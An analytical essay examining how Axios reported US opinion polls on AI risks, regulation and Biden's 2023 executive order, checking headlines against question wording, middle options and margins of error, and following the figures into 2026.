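On 19 September Axios reported on MITRE's survey of 2,063 adults under the headline "Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks". The headline was based on the finding that 54% were more concerned about the risks than excited about the potential benefits. MITRE had written only that most adults were "more concerned than excited".

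Concern and excitement are feelings, while the headline describes a judgement about harms and benefits. A patient may be more frightened of an operation than excited about it and still think it worth having. In Pew's August survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, but more respondents thought AI helped than hurt in five of the eight areas listed in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). For doctors' care the split was 37% to 20%, and for finding products online 49% to 15%. Opinion was least favourable on privacy, where 10% thought AI helped and 53% thought it hurt.

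One available survey, Stevens Institute of Technology (2023), did ask about the balance. It found that 38% of adults thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, down from 48% in 2021. The Axios headline was therefore probably literally true, as 62% did not say that the positives were greater. But "most don't believe" groups people who are undecided or see an even balance with the sceptics. The same headline would have been true in 2021, when 52% did not say that the positives were greater, even though people who saw more positives outnumbered those who saw more negatives by 48% to 29%.

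Six days earlier, AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* had made a similar leap. It announced that voters "Say AI Risks Outweigh Benefits" because 71% chose a statement that said both that the risks were greater and that "we should err on the side of caution". Respondents who expected large benefits but still wanted caution had no option that matched their view.

Axios reported a stronger finding in its next bullet. The share of people who considered today's AI technologies safe and secure had fallen to 39%, from the 48% that MITRE (2023) had published in February. Each survey had about 2,050 respondents. Chance could easily produce a difference of about 3 points between random samples of that size, and the drop was three times as large. The finding was also timely, because the first survey was conducted before ChatGPT's release and the second after it, and MITRE had put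 declining trust in its own headline.

Axios gave little support for two of its comments on the poll. It called the data "some of the first to highlight the growing support" for regulation, although it had published AIPI's figures on regulation in August, and its story gave no percentage for regulation. MITRE's release gave support by generation, from 78% among Gen Z to 90% among baby boomers. These figures are close to the 82% of all adults who had wanted regulation in November 2022. Axios also wrote, without citing anyone, that it was "pretty typical" for adults to be anxious in the early days of an innovation.

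### Where the excited people went

MITRE's *AI Trends* puts the excited share at 46% and the concerned share at 54%. These add up to 100%, so Harris almost certainly didn't let people answer "both equally" or "not sure". Pew included a middle option when it asked 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Together with AIPI's, that makes three polls within four weeks.

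| Survey, summer 2023 | More excited | Middle answer | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE-Harris, 13–17 July | 46% | Not offered | 54% |
| AIPI/YouGov, 18–21 July | 21% | 16% ("totally neutral") | 62% |
| Pew, 31 July–6 August | 10% | 36% ("equally") | 52% |

The concerned share varies by only 10 points, while the excited share more than quadruples from the lowest reading to the highest. To see how much of this the middle answer could explain, suppose Pew had used a forced choice and a fraction q of its middle group had picked excitement. The excited share would then be

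10 + 36q per cent.

If the group had split evenly, q would be ½ and the result 28%, 18 points short of MITRE's 46%. Matching MITRE's figure requires q to be 1, meaning that every ambivalent person picks excitement. That is hard to believe, especially as the slowdown questions suggest that people in the middle lean towards caution when they have to choose.

The missing middle answer accounts for part of the gap, perhaps half, and differences in wording could well explain the rest. MITRE contrasted excitement about "potential benefits" with concern about "potential risks", and potential benefits could include cures for diseases. Pew asked about more AI in daily life, which may have made people think of customer-service chatbots. The samples differed too, since Pew recruits its panel at random and Harris added MITRE's questions to a general online survey. A journalist could safely report from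 any of the three polls that most people were more concerned than excited, but the share who were excited varied so much by pollster that any report of it needed to include the question.

Pew had also asked its panel almost the same question twice before. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Between the last two polls, the middle group shrank from 46% to 36% and the excited group from 15% to 10%. Most of the net change therefore came from the ambivalent group, whose answer a forced-choice question doesn't offer. Over the same months, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. If the worry had been the ordinary nervousness about a new invention that Axios described, one might have expected more familiarity to calm it.

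### Worry and speed in 2025

In October 2025, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* reported Pew's finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about the same in August 2023, but Axios gave no earlier reading, so readers could easily have thought that concern was rising. Axios also left out the people who were equally concerned and excited. The survey covered the United States and 25 other countries, and Italy tied with the United States for first place. But Americans were far more concerned than people in South Korea and India, where 16% and 19% were more concerned than excited.

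Axios had returned to the question of speed that May. *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if that meant mistakes. This was another forced choice, and each option combined speed with quality, so a person who simply disliked faulty products would have picked the first. Axios concluded that the public "would be happy to hit the brakes", and its "thought bubble" suggested that people had learned from smartphones and social media, a motive the reported question did not cover. Support for going slowly was lowest among millennials, at 63%, and highest among baby boomers, at 91%.

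The conclusion now seems sounder than the question it was based on. YouGov (2026) reported a poll from 29 May to 1 June that let respondents say AI was advancing at about the right pace. In that poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said about the right pace and 1% said too slowly. On a similar question in 2023, AIMS had found that 49% thought the pace was too fast.

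## Axios's own surveys and Biden's executive order

Axios paid for its own research in the second half of 2023. Morning Consult polled 2,203 adults for it in mid-August and another 2,203 at the end of October. Over the same months, Axios worked with Syracuse University and the research company Generation Lab to survey computer science professors twice. The October poll closed the day before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Axios published the results eight days after the signing and wrote in the headline that AI regulation "is not a priority for Americans". In a think tank's poll that autumn, however, 69% of voters supported the order.

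### Elections, loss of control and fifteen priorities

Axios led its story on the August poll with the finding that 53% of adults expected misinformation spread by AI to affect who won the 2024 election. Further down, it reported that nearly two-thirds thought humans would definitely or probably lose control of AI. Of that group, 54% expected it within five years, or about 35% of all adults. But only 22% of adults thought AI was already smarter than humans, while 34% thought humans were still smarter. Axios did not explain what "lose control" meant, and respondents could have pictured anything from a rogue machine to a recommendation algorithm that its owners no longer understand.

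On regulation, Axios concluded that there was "no consensus". One in three respondents thought effective regulation of AI was impossible, and 26% chose a new federal agency as the best option. A month earlier, Axios had presented AIPI's poll, in which 56% of voters supported such an agency, as an example of rare agreement. Both results can be right, because a person who would accept a new agency but would rather leave the job to an existing regulator counts as a supporter in AIPI's poll and not in Axios's. Axios did not mention the earlier figure, so regular readers saw opposite conclusions within five weeks, with no explanation.

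In October Morning Consult asked about 15 political priorities, and regulating AI ranked 11th. The top four were preventing a government shutdown, cutting the deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy. Axios reported that 27% called AI regulation a top priority and 33% called it "important, but a lower priority". Since 60% thought it important, the headline went too far, and "Not a top priority for most Americans" would have been accurate.

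The rank also depended on how the list divided issues. Regulating technology companies, which many people would consider much the same subject, was listed separately and came 14th, with 22% calling it a top priority. Only five points separated 11th place from 14th. Axios did not give percentages for the leading items, so readers could not tell how far behind AI was. The interviews took place three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, while Congress faced a deadline to fund the government, which put less urgent issues at a disadvantage.

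Although respondents to the same poll gave AI low priority, 69% were concerned about its development, half worried about its effect on their jobs or the jobs of people they relied on, and 78% wanted political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. Doubts about whether regulation could work had probably not changed much since August either. Axios reported that 44% of women and 23% of men thought it impossible to regulate AI. Since women are about 51% of adults, that comes to roughly 34% overall, close to the one in three reported in August.

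### What changed between August and October

The share expecting AI misinformation to affect the election rose from 53% to 58%, which Axios called an "uptick". For two independent random samples, the margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47/2,203 + 0.58 × 0.42/2,203) = 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. Weighting widens it. If Morning Consult's weights were as uneven as those in YouGov's August survey, the margin would be about 3.4 points, still well below 5. Morning Consult's panel consists of volunteers, so the formula is only a guide, but a bias of the same size in both months would cancel out of the difference. The rise was therefore probably real, provided the question stayed the same. In September Axios described the effect as being on "who wins" and in November as being on the election, and misinformation could affect an election without deciding it.

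Axios reported another increase, from 35% to 41%, in the share who said AI would damage "trust in elections". The 35% is harder to trace, because the August story included two results on trust.

| Axios story | What respondents said AI would do | All adults | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Make them less trusting of the results | "one-third" | 47% | 27% |
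| 11 September | Decrease their trust in election advertising | 35% | 42% | 33% |
| 7 November | Negatively affect trust in elections | 35% in August, 41% in October | Not given | Not given |

The party figures differ, so these were two separate questions in August. The 35% in the November story matches the figure for advertising, which suggests that Axios reported distrust of campaign advertisements as distrust of elections. But the "one-third" who would trust the results less could also have been 35%, loosely rounded. Morning Consult's crosstabs would show which reading is right, but searches found no public copy. Under either reading, a rise of six points is more than chance would usually produce. The difference matters because people who distrust election results may not accept them, whereas distrusting advertisements may simply be sensible.

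### The professors

Axios's *Exclusive survey* reported the answers of 213 computer science professors at 65 leading American universities. A federal agency was the most popular choice to govern AI, at 37%, followed by a global organisation or treaty (22%), Congress (16%), the White House (4%) and the private sector (3%). The headline was that experts "favor new U.S. agency to govern AI", although the agency fell short of a majority. Axios's opening sentence was more accurate because it combined the agency with the global regulator, for a total of 59%.

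About one in six professors said AI shouldn't or couldn't be regulated. Axios cited this result in the newsletter version of its August poll story to report that the public was more sceptical than computer scientists about whether regulation could work. The comparison is sound, since one in three of the public called effective regulation impossible, and the professors' figure includes even those who thought regulation undesirable. The professors were also less likely than the public to expect humans to lose control of AI. About a fifth were sure that AI would stay under human control, and the rest were divided between those who thought it would probably or definitely escape and those who thought it probably wouldn't.

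The second survey, of 216 professors, ran from 25 to 30 October. Axios' *Expert survey* led with the 56% who considered AI executives disingenuous in asking the government to regulate their industry. The questionnaire (Generation Lab, 2023) offered four answers and no neutral one: 6% chose "extremely sincere", 38% "pretty sincere", 40% "pretty disingenuous" and 16% "extremely disingenuous". The professors were therefore fairly evenly divided, and most chose the milder answers. Even a random sample of 216 people would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points, enough to put the majority in doubt. Axios had some further support for its headline, as 58% of the professors called AI company leaders dishonest and untrustworthy.

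Other results in the same story look different when compared with the questionnaire. Axios wrote that 85% believed AI could be "at least somewhat effective" in predicting criminal behaviour. That total includes the 44% who chose "limited effectiveness". Without them it is 41%, and Axios could as accurately have reported that 59% thought AI had limited effectiveness or none. Axios also reported that 55% favoured or leaned towards a national stockpile of AI chips. The respondents worked at universities, and the question described the stockpile as giving access to "universities and others who lack access".

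Axios warned in both stories that an expert survey is not a poll and "does not necessarily reflect the views of the population at large". This was the most careful explanation of method in any of its 2023 survey stories. But the warning didn't cover the wording of answers, which was the second story's weakest point.

### How Axios presented the executive order

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful new AI models to notify the government when training them and to share safety test results before release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. On the morning of 30 October, Axios told AI+ subscribers that "Biden's 'aggressive' AI order will make firms share some test data". Axios was quoting Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who had called the order the next step in "an aggressive strategy".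 Axios AM, the site's general morning newsletter, adopted Reed's word without quotation marks in the headline of its top story, "Biden's aggressive AI move" (Axios, 2023).

AI+ also reported that the testing rule would apply only to future models above a certain level of computing power and would not restrict any AI tool already on the market. Axios AM left out these limits and described the rule as a significant step towards transparency that a "secretive industry" might not welcome. Both newsletters said the administration accepted that executive orders can't replace legislation.

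By 1 November the tone had changed. In the lead story of AI+, Ryan Heath called the order "more carrot than stick" and noted that it did not require licences for the most advanced models, ban the riskiest uses, or require disclosure of training data. Axios reported that the threshold for testing was 10²⁶ computing operations during training, which experts it cited said would exclude nearly every service then available. Heath also pointed out that nobody knew what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results, and that a later president could reverse the order, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

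This was good reporting on the policy, better in the second issue than in the first, but none of the three newsletters cites any polling on AI, even though Axios had published its own figures on regulation in September. Likewise, the 7 November story about the public's priorities never mentions the order. Respondents had finished answering before Biden signed it, but the story gives the interview dates only in the methodology note at the end, so a reader could easily have taken the low ranking as the public's response to his plan.

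### Two polls on the order

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,132 registered voters through online panels after the order came out. It reported that 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. The sponsor's leaning is a reason to discount the results somewhat, but a 54-point lead is far too large for the stated 3.8-point margin of error to explain, and probably too large for the wording alone. On another question, 75% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much.

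Ipsos, a commercial pollster with no stake in the order, got similar numbers using a different method. It published them under the title *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, but did not mention Biden or an order in its questionnaire (Ipsos, 2023). On 7 and 8 November, it showed 1,120 adults ten "proposed policy initiatives around AI" and asked about each. Support ranged from 76% for standards and tests to make AI safe to 48% for more federal research funding, with 71% supporting guidance to stop landlords and federal programmes using AI to discriminate.

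The poll left out Biden's name, so Republicans could judge the ideas without first deciding what they thought of the president. But this also means that Ipsos did not measure support for the order, since many voters who like a proposal like it less once they learn who made it. Several items were hard to dislike, such as privacy legislation "to protect all Americans, especially kids". The list also omitted the requirement that companies share their test results, which Axios had treated as the order's main news. Support was lower and the parties were further apart when an item involved spending, with 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanting more money for research.

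There is no known Axios report on either poll. On 9 November, the date on the Ipsos results, Axios (2023) sent its Pro Policy newsletter subscribers an account of its own AI conference and a roundup of technology bills. Readers who relied on Axios that month therefore learned that AI regulation ranked 11th, but not that most people liked the regulation Biden had just announced.

### Broad support and low priority

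Those two findings are compatible. People can say they support a policy if they prefer it to doing nothing, but when asked about priorities, they have to weigh it against health care and the economy. Axios's October poll shows both attitudes in the same sample. At least 42% of adults were concerned about AI but did not call regulating it a top priority. That minimum assumes that everyone who did call it a top priority was among the 69% who were concerned.

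Low attention to AI helps explain why so many people were in this position. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), based on a probability panel interviewed the week before Axios's October poll, found that 66% favoured a federal ban on false AI images in political advertisements and that 54% had read or heard little about AI. People who have barely followed the subject can dislike faked campaign images without wanting Congress to make them its top priority.

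A voter can sincerely prefer candidates who want to regulate AI and still vote on inflation or abortion. Advocates sometimes treat that preference as a sign of urgency. In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* announced that voters preferred candidates who wanted to regulate AI to those who favoured a hands-off approach.

### Why Congress waited

Axios took the public's "lack of urgency" in its ranking as a sign that Congress might put off decisions on regulation until after the 2024 election. *Axios Survey of Americans on AI Regulation* (2023), a post from the same week on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, repeated the prediction that without public pressure Congress "might do nothing for now".

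This forecast was right. When Axios published the poll, the Senate was still gathering advice, and it held its seventh AI forum on 29 November (Patlan and Lau, 2023, *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House set up an AI task force the following year. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of registered voters from that period, found that very large majorities in both parties supported seven proposals then before Congress and the executive branch. Congress passed no general law on AI before the election. Heath had suggested on 1 November that members might at least unite around a narrow problem, such as AI in campaigns. They eventually united around a different one, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and the law came in May 2025.

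The explanation is much less well supported than the forecast. If urgency determined what Congress does, its record on the other items in the poll should follow their ranking. Congress did avert the shutdown that topped the list. But cutting the deficit came second, and the deficit grew over the next fiscal year. Regulating technology companies came 14th, yet in April 2024 Congress passed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Members acted because they were worried about China, and there was little sign that voters were demanding the law.

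Political advertising is an even better test. The election set a fixed deadline, 78% of Axios's respondents wanted disclosure, and Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced bills to require disclaimers and to ban deceptive AI advertisements. Axios's Pro Policy newsletter reported that Microsoft had endorsed the ban. The bills had to pass before the election to protect it, and Congress passed neither. Stronger public pressure might have changed that, but Axios itself had given other reasons for inaction during the year, including gridlock (in March) and a Morning Consult analyst's view that distrust of institutions put regulation in "peril" (in September). The November story left out another possible reason, which was that the executive order gave members of Congress grounds to let the agencies go first.

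### Urgency in 2026

Voters now describe AI regulation in stronger terms. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May, in which 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. Voters under 30 were less likely to give one of these answers (69%) than voters aged 65 and over (84%).

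Fox's 77% and Morning Consult's 27% from October 2023 don't show that urgency nearly tripled, because the two polls asked different questions. Fox asked voters about AI regulation by itself, so they could call it extremely urgent and say the same about many other issues. Morning Consult had asked adults to sort AI regulation among 14 other issues. Concern has very likely grown since 2023, but only a repeat of the original list would show whether AI has moved up it, and no repeat is known.

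Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. The Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults, from February 2026, measured support for regulation but not how urgent people thought it was. The 5-point gap is too small to show that Republicans are now keener, because the margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. The result still looks very different from Monmouth's in January 2023, when support for a federal agency was 34 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Axios was as careful as usual with the numbers but less careful about the subject. Its first sentence refers to regulating technology companies while the figures below are about regulating AI, and Morning Consult's respondents had ranked those two things three places apart.

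Support for particular rules seems to have stayed about the same. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, an AIPI poll in June 2026 found that 68% of likely voters, including 64% of Republicans, favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. In 2023 AIPI had found that 69% of voters, and also 64% of Republicans, supported Biden's order. The two polls asked about different policies and had the same sponsor. The newer poll followed an executive order in which President Trump asked developers to submit their models for review voluntarily. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a nationally representative university survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

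Americans have not become more hopeful that regulation will work. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a January Fox News poll that put the figure among voters at 63%. Both polls asked about the government's ability, whereas one in three of Axios's 2023 respondents doubted that anyone could regulate AI effectively.
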